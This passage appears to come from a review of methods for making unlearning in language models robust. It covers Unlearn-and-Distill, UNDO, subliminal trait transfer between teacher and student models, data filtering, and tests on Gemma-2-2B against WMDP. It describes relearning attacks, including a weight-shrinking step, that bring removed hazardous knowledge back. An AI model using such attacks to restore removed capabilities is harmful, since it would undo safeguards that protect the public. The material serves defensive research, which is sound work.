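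The effect was strongest when teacher and student started from the same weights, and Cloud and colleagues' theory gives a reason. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarizes the theory as a claim about a single training step. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let training move the teacher by a small amount $\delta$, to $\theta_0 + \delta$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

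$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \delta.$$

To see whether this step takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own movement:

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input. So training on numbers, or on anything else, moves the student toward the teacher and can pass on any trait the teacher acquired. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ and the guarantee no longer holds.

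This is reassuring for Unlearn-and-Distill, because the student starts from fresh random weights. The theory also suggests not reusing the random seed that produced the reference model's initial weights. A student that starts from the reference model's trained weights shares much more with its teacher, so subliminal learning is more likely. None of these papers tests unlearning, so this is inference.

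Transfer can still occur when teacher and student start from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with small open Pythia models, fine-tuning teachers to prefer a particular animal. Control students learned from an unbiased model's numbers. A student passed the test if it gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. When teacher and student began as copies of the same model, 97% of students passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% passed. The median gain was 0.8 points in that case, but the largest was 61.1.

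Another experiment by Tang and colleagues is closer to Unlearn-and-Distill because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student continued passages of ordinary text, screened to exclude the target animal, and trained on the teacher's predictions at each token. It still picked up a preference for bears. Removing 43 animal names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. Much of the preference had therefore passed through the extra probability the teacher gave to animal words, even in passages that never mentioned a bear. This is the same problem as in the data center example, and fresh weights offer no obvious protection against it.

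Even so, these students were all pretrained models that had already learned the concept of a bear, so training only had to shift their preference toward it. An untrained student would have to learn the removed capability itself, which probably takes much more information. Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds it only with low-rank training, which updates a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, but Tang and colleagues also saw it with full fine-tuning. Unlearn-and-Distill trains the whole network, so how much a distilled student could pick up this way depends partly on which finding holds.

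### Is the teacher just a filter?

Fabien Roger, a researcher who has worked on unlearning, doubted that using an unlearned teacher improves much on data filtering. As he understands RMU, the unlearned model produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally. If so, the model contains a hidden classifier, and distilling it amounts to filtering the data with that classifier. A developer could get the same effect more directly by training an ordinary classifier on the same few labels and running it over the pretraining text. The student would then train on noise where the classifier flagged the text and on the original model's probabilities elsewhere.

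The developers replied that filtering requires labeling all the pretraining data, while their method needs labels for only a tiny fraction. As Roger pointed out, this does not answer his proposal, because his classifier also learns from a small labeled set and then labels the rest automatically.

Their argument about iteration is stronger. A developer can unlearn a model, test its behavior, and repeat until the result is satisfactory before starting the long distillation run. With filtering, the developer finds out what the model can do only after training it, and dangerous abilities may arise from combinations of documents that each look harmless. Roger answered that testing the unlearned model's behavior is not enough, because unlearning is shallow. A model may refuse to help with a bioweapon and still predict the relevant pretraining passages well, in which case the student will learn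 from them. A developer would have to check the teacher's predictions on those passages, and could just as easily check a classifier on them.

The remaining issue is leakage on harmless text. Foote argued that unlearning can change the teacher's probabilities there too, whereas a filter leaves the original model's probabilities unchanged on every passage it lets through. Roger expected an RMU model to match the original so closely on harmless text that it would leak just as much, though he was only about 60% sure. Nobody in the discussion had run the experiment. The informal tests partly support each view. Both approaches worked for Korean and had trouble with TinyStories, which fits Roger's view. But the TinyStories student of the original model knew the forget data from the start, while the unlearned teacher's student is reported only to have relearned it under attack.

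This kind of leakage happens only when the student learns from a model's probabilities. In the usual form of data filtering, the new model trains on the remaining text without a teacher, so it can learn about location Y only from sentences the filter missed.

### What filtering costs

Lee and colleagues say that labeling a whole pretraining corpus is often infeasible. But in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) labeled one for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

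A two-stage filter was designed to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from a language model's pretraining data with little computation. Another language model extracted a list of technical terms from scientific papers on the subject. A text search then kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the corpus, and a small classifier reviewed the rest. The whole procedure, including preparing the word list and training the classifier, took 0.83% as many operations as training the model itself. A variant that used the word list alone for most of the data took 0.61%.

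The classifier was trained on 198,184 documents, most of which human experts had not labeled individually. About 74,000 were papers from the corpora that accompany WMDP, and language models had rewritten or labeled the others. Such material is expensive to gather, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for WMDP's datasets and tests together. Unlearning doesn't avoid this expense, because it needs a forget set on the same subject. Lee and colleagues, for example, used WMDP's corpora in their experiments on hazardous knowledge.

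The filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on a version of the WMDP biology questions that is hard to answer by guesswork, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. On a harder version, which doesn't present the answer options side by side, filtering lowered scores from 36% to about 25%, the level of chance. The filtered models' average score on four general tests stayed within two points of the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers from the forget set for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By their account, the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

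This attack had twenty times as many steps as the one on the distilled students, and nearly forty times as many tokens as the Korean version. The two are still hard to compare, because Lee and colleagues searched over ten learning rates while O'Brien and colleagues report one, and because a model learns different things from Korean text than from virology papers. O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that 10,000 steps is a high bar in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand more. They expect attackers to have more trouble obtaining good data.

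The claim that filtering is impractical is weak for a company about to train a new model, at least when the subject has a distinctive vocabulary. It is stronger for a model that already exists, because the company would have to retrain from scratch. But full Unlearn-and-Distill also requires a training run of about that length, plus the teacher's computation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it needed fewer labels than filtering and retraining and allowed the teacher to be tested before distillation, but it used no less compute. A shorter distillation run, or one the company had already planned, would change the comparison.

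Distillation may share some of filtering's weaknesses. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and a distilled student that reads well could presumably do the same. O'Brien and colleagues also found that models trained on text filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They count Lee and colleagues' result as support for the claim about knowledge. The distillation experiments tested Korean and multiplication, which a model has to learn from examples, so they leave open whether a fresh student would also lose a tendency that its teacher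 had merely stopped showing.

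## Distilling into a noised copy, and what it costs

Unlearn-and-Distill takes a lot of compute because it discards every trained weight, including those that support English or addition. Lee and colleagues also developed Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), a method between ordinary unlearning and a fresh start. The student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The developer chooses how much to damage it, and more damage means a longer repair but, if the method works, more resistance to relearning.

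UNDO begins with ordinary unlearning, and the unlearned model becomes the teacher. The next step copies the teacher and changes every weight in the copy:

$$\theta_{\text{noised}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the old weights shrink towards zero. $N$ stands for random values, which Lee and colleagues draw by Xavier initialization, and $\beta$ scales them. In the last step, the damaged copy trains on pretraining text to minimize the forward KL divergence from the intact teacher. Training stops when the copy regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one pass over the pretraining data, whichever comes first.

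Take a weight of 0.20, with $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a random draw of 0.05. The new weight is

$$0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.080 + 0.003 = 0.083.$$

Noising changes the weights almost entirely by shrinking them. A different draw of the random noise would make little difference, because in a layer with 320 inputs and 1,280 outputs Xavier values never exceed about 0.06, so the noise moves each weight by less than 0.004. If the trained weights are about as large as freshly initialized ones, the noised layer has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

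The published code adds noise to weight matrices but only shrinks one-dimensional parameters, such as the scale factors in normalization layers. Large matrices also get very little noise, because Xavier's range narrows as a matrix grows. The bilingual model's largest matrix holds 320 numbers for each of roughly 256,000 tokens, or about 82 million of the model's 100 million parameters. At the same settings, the noise in that matrix never exceeds 0.0003, so noising most of the model's parameters does little more than shrink them.

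When $\alpha = 0$, the copy is identical to the teacher, so the divergence between them is zero and distillation leaves the unlearned model unchanged. When $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, nothing remains of the old weights and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

### Shrink-and-perturb

Shrinking weights and adding noise is an older technique, invented to preserve what a network had learned. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) studied networks that have to be updated as new data arrive. Continuing to train from the old weights, known as a warm start, saves time but produces a worse network than starting from random weights. In one test, an image classifier that trained on half of a photograph collection and then on all of it correctly classified 74.4% of unseen photographs, compared with 78.0% for one that trained on the whole collection from random weights. Even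 a few passes over the first half did some harm.

Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. UNDO does the same with $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$. In an experiment where photographs arrived a thousand at a time, a network with $\lambda = 0.6$ was as accurate as one retrained from random weights and took much less time to train. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) later used the technique on a fixed collection of images, adding 0.4 times the old weights to 0.1 times freshly initialized ones. UNDO with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$ uses similar multipliers, 0.4 and 0.06.

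Ash and Adams liked shrinking because it mostly preserves how a network ranks its possible answers. They proved this for a simple network with $L$ layers, rectified linear units (which set negative values to zero), no bias terms and no normalization. Shrinking multiplies every weight by $\lambda$ and therefore the logits by $\lambda^L$, which lowers the network's confidence but keeps its answers in the same order. With three layers and $\lambda = 0.6$, logits of 5 and 2 become 1.08 and 0.43. If those are the only two options, the probability of the first falls from 0.95 to 0.66, so it is still the more likely answer.

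Shrinkage therefore seems a poor way to forget, although the proof does not cover language models, which contain normalization and attention. Lee and colleagues describe the shrinkage as damage to the whole network. The training that follows probably matters as much as the damage. Ash and Adams found that a warm-started network gets much larger gradients from new examples than from familiar ones. Shrinking raises the loss on the familiar examples too, so the network has to learn from both again.

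In UNDO, the student relearns from the teacher's outputs. Shrinking the student's weights makes its predictions on English text too uncertain, and training it to match the teacher's confident predictions restores its English. On Korean text, a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt gives nearly uniform predictions. If shrinking has already made the student's predictions nearly uniform too, they are already close to the teacher's, so distillation does little to restore its Korean. This explanation is an inference, and nobody has traced what happens to the Korean inside the weights.

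In the earlier toy model, whose output is $abx$, unlearning set $a$ to 0 but left $b = 5$, so one attack step restored the old output of 5 for $x = 1$. Ignoring the noise, the shrinkage in UNDO with $\alpha = 0.6$ reduces $b$ to 2. The same attack step then raises $a$ to $0.04 \times 5 \times 2 = 0.4$ and the output to 0.8. In general, the output after one step is $0.2b^2$, so with $\alpha = 0.8$, which shrinks $b$ to 1, the output is only 0.2. The fresh model, with $b = 0.1$, reached only 0.002.

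Distillation changes nothing in the toy model, because teacher and student both output zero. In a real network, a weight like $b$ would also support capabilities we want to keep, so the repair would change it further. That change could overwrite what the weight did for Korean, or restore it together with the English. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

### How much robustness the compute buys

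Lee and colleagues measure the result with two fractions. If $P$ is a model's performance on the forget task after a relearning attack, the robustness fraction is

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where the filtered model is the oracle. Suppose that an attack brings accuracy on multiplication and division to 0.80 after unlearning alone, 0.50 after data filtering and 0.62 after UNDO. Then

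$$R = \frac{0.62 - 0.80}{0.50 - 0.80} = \frac{-0.18}{-0.30} = 0.6,$$

which means that UNDO closed 60% of the gap. A value of 0 means no improvement on ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resists the attack as well as the oracle.

The fraction doesn't measure how much the attacker recovered. If a long attack brought the same three accuracies to 0.86, 0.84 and 0.85, $R$ would be 0.5, even though the attacker had recovered nearly everything from all three models. The fraction is most informative when the attack leaves a wide gap between the unlearned model and the oracle.

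The compute fraction divides the number of training steps UNDO takes by the number it takes to train the filtered model:

$$C = \frac{S_{\text{UNDO}}}{S_{\text{filtered}}}.$$

Lee and colleagues examined how the two fractions vary together by applying UNDO to their MaxEnt-unlearned models with eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. They repeated the runs with five random seeds and report the median.

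Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more robustness and took more compute in both settings. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed the relearning of Korean. In arithmetic, useful gains began only at about $\alpha = 0.55$. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it means a developer can't assume that a small amount of damage will add robustness for every capability.

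At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student needed about 35% of the pretraining corpus to recover in the language setting and about 20% in arithmetic. For the bilingual model, 35% of the corpus is about 700 million tokens, while the English-only oracle trained on 1 billion. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute.

The saving is less certain than it looks, because $C$ counts steps, not arithmetic operations. In a distillation step the teacher also processes the text, which adds a third to the operations by the rule of thumb given earlier. In the arithmetic setting, pretraining and distillation used batches of the same size, so 60% of the steps would take about 80% of the operations needed to train the filtered model, and 80% of the steps would take about 107%. In the language setting, the distillation batches were only 60% as large as the pretraining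 batches, so the fraction of steps overstates UNDO's compute.

The stopping rule also reduces UNDO's compute. A model usually makes its last few percent of progress slowly, so stopping at 95% of a target saves compute whatever the starting weights, while the filtered model trained to the end of its schedule. A fairer comparison would distill into a randomly initialized student and stop at the same 95%, but the sweep ends at $\alpha = 0.8$. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the saving comes from reusing old weights.

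Stopping 5% short of the teacher's performance also lowers quality, on top of any damage from the unlearning. In arithmetic, a student that stops at 95% of the MaxEnt teacher's score solves about 75.5% of the addition and subtraction problems, 12 points below the original model. For the bilingual model, a student whose English loss is 5% higher than the teacher's 4.99 has a loss of about 5.24, which means it typically assigns the correct next token about a fifth less probability than the teacher does.

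### Does the noise matter?

In a second sweep on the bilingual model, Lee and colleagues combined $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. They distilled each student until it was within 5% of the teacher's English performance. How well a student resisted relearning and how long it took to repair depended mostly on $\alpha$, and less on the noise scale $\beta$. Full Xavier noise ($\beta = 1$) could help when $\alpha$ was only 0.1, but otherwise smaller $\beta$ values usually worked about as well or better.

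This is consistent with the formula. At $\beta = 0.1$ the noise is too small to hide the old weights, so if noise were essential, raising $\beta$ tenfold should have helped a great deal. Lee and colleagues later set $\beta$ to 0 when they applied UNDO to a pretrained model, and they regard widespread damage to the network as the key idea. Shrinking is a convenient way to cause that damage. The sweep covered only one small model and one capability, though, so it doesn't show that random noise is useless.

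Ash and Adams had found a clearer benefit from noise. In their image experiments, adding a little noise after shrinking the weights made training faster and often made the network more accurate. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking the weights made training much longer and did not fully solve the warm-start problem. They took the noise from a scaled-down, randomly initialized network, as UNDO does, because standard initialization uses different ranges for different kinds of parameters.

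They also repeated the treatment before every round of training, whereas UNDO damages the model once. A reader of Lee and colleagues' work asked whether several rounds of light damage, each followed by distillation, would do better than one heavy round for the same compute. Two rounds at $\alpha = 0.37$ multiply the old weights by $0.63 \times 0.63 \approx 0.4$, about the same as one round at $\alpha = 0.6$, though the training in between would also change them. Lee and colleagues replied that they had tried spreading the noise out, and that adding it all at once made distillation faster for the same total noise and robustness. They had not tested this thoroughly, and they published no figures.

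One round of heavy damage may be better than several light ones because a lightly damaged student soon matches its teacher again, though this explanation is only a guess. The student could recover by scaling its old weights back up, including those that hold the unwanted capability, and the next round would then have to undo that scaling.

### Other methods under the same attack

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with the three fine-tuning methods and with three others designed with robustness in mind. One was UNDIAL, the self-distillation method described earlier. The others were Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) and Representation Noising (RepNoise), both of which they added to MaxEnt.

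SAM prepares a model for small changes to its weights. If $L$ is the unlearning loss, it looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

The inner part finds the shift $\epsilon$, of length at most $\rho$, that most undoes the unlearning. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the unlearning persists even after this shift. A relearning attack also changes the weights, so a model that tolerates small shifts should be harder to attack. Lee and colleagues tried eight values of $\rho$ between 0.001 and 0.1.

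RepNoise adds noise to the model's activations on the text to be forgotten, so that later layers can extract less from them. UNDO instead adds noise to the weights, which affects every kind of text. The comparison included eight combinations of RepNoise's settings.

For UNDO, Lee and colleagues fixed $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1 and stopped distillation at eight levels of recovery. They tested every method before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning, and after 500 steps. Forty steps is a light attack, using at most about 650,000 tokens of Korean or 150,000 tokens of arithmetic mixed with English.

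GradDiff and MaxEnt again looked good before the attack but deteriorated rapidly under it. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect as the attack grew stronger. UNDO resisted the attack better than the other methods at every strength in both settings, and came close to the filtered model. By the 500-step test, no other method in the comparison combined retained ability and resistance as well.

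UNDO used much more compute than the fine-tuning methods. They ran for between ten and a few hundred steps, while UNDO's student trained on a fifth to a third of the pretraining corpus. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that this extra training alone does not explain UNDO's better results, because even a full pass over the data did not make a student with undamaged weights resistant.

UNDIAL's result is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Like UNDO, UNDIAL trains a model towards altered predictions, but it leaves the starting weights undamaged. The two methods also differ in their training targets and length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of damaging the weights. UNDIAL was also designed to unlearn memorized text, which is much narrower than Korean or multiplication.

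SAM is weak probably because it protects the model within a small region around its current weights, and 500 steps at the attacker's best learning rate may well carry the weights out of that region. A larger $\rho$ would protect a larger region but make training harder, and the sweep found no value that solved both problems.

### The dispute over cost

Lee and colleagues posted a summary of their results online in June 2025, and Fabien Roger, who had questioned the advantage over data filtering, also found UNDO underwhelming. He had hoped that about 1% of the pretraining compute could make a model resist relearning almost perfectly. By his reading of the curves, getting even 50% of the robustness takes about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, which he called "brutally expensive".

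Roger also doubted that anyone would want the middle of the range. A company willing to spend half the cost of retraining could spend somewhat more and distill an unlearned model into fresh weights. That procedure is more familiar and would give more robustness, without adding an experimental step to a very expensive run.

The developers acknowledged that 30% for 50% is a substantial trade-off, but pointed out that no such trade-off had been available before. They also thought that the robustness fraction understated the method's robustness, because their attack was strong enough to teach even the oracle a good deal of multiplication. The attack's strength is a fair defense of the absolute results, but it does not by itself explain a low fraction, because $R$ already compares UNDO with the oracle under the same attack.

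They mainly replied that the percentages are better for comparing noise levels than for predicting how much compute a real company would need. They suspected that they had trained the reference models too briefly, which makes the compute for any repair look large relative to pretraining. The figures support this. The bilingual model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the arithmetic model on only a third of a token per parameter. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly 2 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, or on the order of 1,000 per parameter.

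If repair took the same number of tokens however long the pretraining, the 700 million tokens that the bilingual student needed at $\alpha = 0.6$ would be only 0.35% of a 200-billion-token run. But there is no evidence that it does. A model that has trained for longer has more ability to restore, and its unwanted capabilities may also take more damage to remove. When Lee and colleagues tried UNDO on a pretrained Gemma model with a tiny share of its original training data, they could not repair the heavier damage.

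The developers also thought that companies would know how to distill faster, and that the added cost would be low for those that already distill their models. The low added cost supports Unlearn-and-Distill more than UNDO, because the student is usually a smaller model, which can't start as a noised copy of a larger one. The developers suggested starting from a noised version of the smaller model instead, but a company without a trained smaller model would also have to pay to train one.

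The most persuasive use of UNDO raised in the exchange is as a trial before full distillation. A company could run UNDO for about 10% of the compute of the full run, attack the result and find out whether its unlearned teacher is good enough. Roger conceded that he had overlooked this use, and that it made low-compute versions of UNDO much more relevant. The trial would have to be sensitive enough to reveal a bad teacher. In arithmetic, values of $\alpha$ below about 0.55 brought little benefit, so a low-compute trial could look disappointing even when the full run would succeed.

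UNDO's savings may also come with a greater risk of subliminal learning, because the student keeps a scaled-down version of its teacher's weights. The theory covers small steps from identical weights, so it gives no firm prediction for a heavily shrunken copy. Still, the protection that Unlearn-and-Distill gets from starting with random weights may weaken in UNDO as $\alpha$ falls.

### Can lasting unlearning ever be cheap?

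The paper's first author later became more pessimistic about finding efficient methods. In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal essay, he argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction, and that the same weights end up supporting many behaviors, so its capabilities are not stored in separate parts. Removing a capability permanently therefore means rebuilding much of the network, and the compute required grows with how much has to change. He suspects that no efficient method will withstand a determined attacker, and that the goal itself "may be incoherent".

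He thinks lasting removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage alone doesn't guarantee it. After shrinking the weights by some percentage, the developer still has to restore the wanted capabilities and then attack the model to check that the others don't return. How much damage is enough probably depends on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability being removed. The sweeps support the dependence on capability, since $\alpha = 0.2$ already helped with Korean but did little for multiplication. The dependence on size and training time is conjecture, because Lee and colleagues did not vary either on its own.

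The experiments don't fully support the essay's strongest claim. The oracle-matching result concerns training on outputs, so it doesn't show that every change to the weights that takes little compute would fail. For example, Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning method largely withstood their relearning attack without extensively rebuilding the model. Lee and colleagues used a different, stronger attack, and it is not yet clear whether the method would withstand it.

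Roger was more hopeful, guessing that 1% of the pretraining compute might be enough if the noise went only into the weights that matter most for the unwanted capability. The developers agreed that targeted noise was promising. The *bitter lessons* essay makes an exception only for sparse models that people can fully interpret, which do not yet exist at the scale of the leading systems. For today's dense networks, it recommends removing the capability when a company is distilling a model anyway, because the company is already using the compute needed to rebuild the weights. It also says that a method requiring little compute may be enough where a serious attack is unlikely.

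## UNDO on a pretrained model and hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues trained the Korean and arithmetic models themselves, so they knew all of the training data. They also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an openly available model that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. They wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and, in separate runs, of cybersecurity. This is much closer to what a company would want from unlearning, but UNDO did less well.

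### What WMDP and MMLU measure

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and MMLU tests general knowledge. Both offer four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. WMDP is a "proxy" because its questions cover background knowledge that would help someone develop a weapon, rather than how to make the weapon itself. Lee and colleagues used all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, with no worked examples in the prompt. They used 40% of the questions in MMLU, which spans dozens of academic subjects, with five worked examples before each.

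WMDP and MMLU scores are not independent. MMLU has questions on virology and computer security, so a model that has lost hazardous knowledge may also score a few points lower on MMLU. A model with general damage will also do worse on WMDP, even if nobody has removed any specific knowledge.

### Rewriting the training texts

WMDP comes with a forget corpus and a retain corpus for each subject, and many researchers also use Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as retain data. Lee and colleagues had trouble unlearning with these texts, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. They suspected that the forget and retain texts differ in many ways unrelated to danger. If the forget texts are research papers and the retain texts are encyclopedia articles, a model can satisfy the unlearning loss by making useless predictions on anything that reads like a research paper, and still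 answer WMDP's short questions correctly.

To remove such differences, they had Gemini Flash, a Google model, write question-and-answer pairs based on passages from each corpus and from Wikipedia. One pair for the cybersecurity forget set explains how randomizing memory addresses makes it harder for an attacker to inject code. The forget and retain examples now had the same form, so they differed mainly in subject. The final forget set consisted of these pairs, and the final retain set was half pairs and half Wikitext.

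The new format also resembles the WMDP test, which should help the unlearning carry over to it. But a model could learn to fail at questions on a subject and still predict ordinary text about it. Lee and colleagues partly guarded against this by using both formats in their attacks. One of the developers has since suggested that RMU's good reputation on WMDP may come partly from the messiness of the original texts.

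### Shrinking Gemma by a quarter

For each subject, Lee and colleagues made one teacher with MaxEnt and one with RMU. Unlearning took 90 steps and at most about 920,000 tokens. They searched over learning rates and the balance between the forget and retain terms. For each method, they picked three good settings and used the resulting model with the highest MMLU score as UNDO's teacher. This choice favors general ability, possibly at the expense of forgetting.

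They then set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. They trained the shrunken copy to match its teacher, using about 300 million tokens. This is more than 300 times as much text as the unlearning used, but 0.015% the size of Gemma's original training corpus. Each run took about seven hours on one H200 data-center graphics processor.

Lee and colleagues had no access to Google's corpus, so they made their own mixture of 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia, 29% synthetic conversations from other language models and 1% questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Unlike the earlier distillation text, which included Korean and multiplication, this mixture contained none of WMDP's forget texts. So the student's loss of hazardous knowledge had to come mostly from shrinking the weights and from whatever effects of unlearning remained in the weights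 it inherited.

Lee and colleagues also tried heavier shrinking. The table's last column gives the share of the original model's advantage over random guessing that remained after distillation.

| $\alpha$ | Weights multiplied by | MMLU after distillation | Lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 1 | 0.55 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0% |

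At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting used to compare methods on Korean and arithmetic, Gemma never did better than guessing. Even the lightest setting scored only 0.49, which is 89% of the original model's 0.55 and short of the earlier standard of 95% recovery.

On average, the UNDO models scored 4.88 points lower on MMLU. Lee and colleagues write "4.88% lower", but they presumably mean percentage points, since 4.88% of 0.55 is less than 3 points and their table shows a drop of 6. A loss of 4.88 points is about a sixth of the original model's lead over guessing.

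### Shrinking the weights before an attack

The relearning attacks varied in data format, training sequence length, and whether the attacker first made a small change to the weights.

| Attacker's training data | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | Weights shrunk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP's forget and retain texts, half each | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 256 tokens |
| Forget and retain questions and answers, half each | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 256 tokens |
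| Half Wikitext, a quarter each of forget and retain questions and answers | No | Yes | Yes, with 1,024 tokens |

Lee and colleagues list eight attacks, though they write of seven, and once of six. The name of the last attack contains "bio", so they may have used it only in biology, which would leave seven for cybersecurity. They varied the learning rate for each attack and, for each unlearning method, counted only the attack that worked best.

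They ran every attack on UNDO but only the most promising ones on all the methods, so any bias from this selection would favor the other methods. But SAM and RepNoise got much less tuning than in the earlier tests. They had one setting each instead of eight, applied on top of two MaxEnt settings.

For the attacks in the last column, the attacker applies UNDO's shrink-and-perturb step before fine-tuning, with $\alpha = 0.05$, which scales every weight by 0.95. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to this attack, although it resisted others better. Lee and colleagues do not quantify or explain the difference.

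One possible explanation is that some unlearning relies on parts of the network cancelling each other out. In a toy model with output $5x - abx$ and $a = b = \sqrt{5}$, the two terms cancel, so the output is zero for every $x$. Shrinking the weights by 5% reduces the first term to $4.75x$. The second term contains two weights, so it shrinks twice, to $0.95^2 \times 5x \approx 4.51x$. The output is now about $0.24x$, so some of the old capability has returned before any training. Another possibility is that shrinking makes the network easier to train, as Ash and Adams found with image classifiers.

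Either way, this step needs no data and almost no compute, so an attacker has little reason to skip it. A relearning test that leaves it out could make a method like RepNoise look stronger than it is. UNDO has already shrunk its student's weights five times as much and then repaired the student, so any fragile cancellation would probably have broken before the attack.

### Slower relearning, but no lead over other methods

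The UNDO model relearned more slowly than a model that had only undergone unlearning, in both subjects and with both kinds of teacher. Lee and colleagues averaged over four random seeds and show the strongest attack for each method. The benefit of damaging and distilling a model therefore extends beyond small models trained for the purpose.

The size of the benefit is harder to judge. The robustness fraction cannot be calculated here because no version of Gemma trained without hazardous biology exists to serve as the oracle. If UNDO's score rises under attack, some of the rise may come from knowledge that any model would learn from the attacker's texts.

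General damage also complicates the result. A model that has lost a fifth of its lead over guessing on MMLU may score lower on WMDP and relearn more slowly just because it is a weaker model. In the extreme case, a model at $\alpha = 0.6$ would presumably be guessing on WMDP, but only because it had forgotten everything else as well. Lee and colleagues don't report a control that shrinks the original Gemma and repairs it with the original as teacher, without any unlearning. If that model also relearned more slowly, general damage would account for part of the effect.

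A plot of each model's MMLU score against its WMDP score after an attack compares the methods on both measures at once. A method is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. UNDO was on the frontier in biology and competitive in cybersecurity. It had been far ahead on Korean and arithmetic, but here other methods offered a similar trade-off without a 300-million-token distillation run.

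Lee and colleagues hypothesize that they distilled for too short a time. With limited compute and without Google's corpus, they could repair only light damage, which gives little robustness. The MMLU scores and the far larger share of the pretraining corpus that the earlier students needed at $\alpha = 0.6$ both fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues expect that a company with its own corpus and more compute would not have the same trouble.

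However, they did not test the hypothesis by distilling for longer. Distilling on 300 million tokens took seven hours, so one run with ten times as many would take about three days on the same processor. That run would show whether MMLU recovers at $\alpha = 0.35$ or higher, and a relearning attack on the resulting model would show whether the extra damage made it more resistant to relearning.

The amount of knowledge that distillation has to restore seems to matter, and Gemma, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, has a great deal. The amount of text relative to the size of the model can't be the whole problem, because Gemma's student received about 0.15 tokens per parameter, while the arithmetic student recovered at $\alpha = 0.6$ with about 0.07, though it had far less to relearn.

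Longer distillation on general biology might also restore some hazardous biology, through the kind of leakage the developers suspected with TinyStories. If hazardous knowledge has a threshold like the one for multiplication, $\alpha = 0.25$ would be too low no matter how long the student trained.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance* would allow a better test, because a researcher could apply UNDO to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the oracle.

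### Related tests by other groups

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published an attempt to repeat UNDO or Unlearn-and-Distill on a pretrained model. Later work on WMDP has mostly tested other methods. For example, Xiao and colleagues compared combinations of fine-tuning methods with SAM and with a technique from Sondej and Yang's *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025). A few papers use parts of the UNDO procedure.

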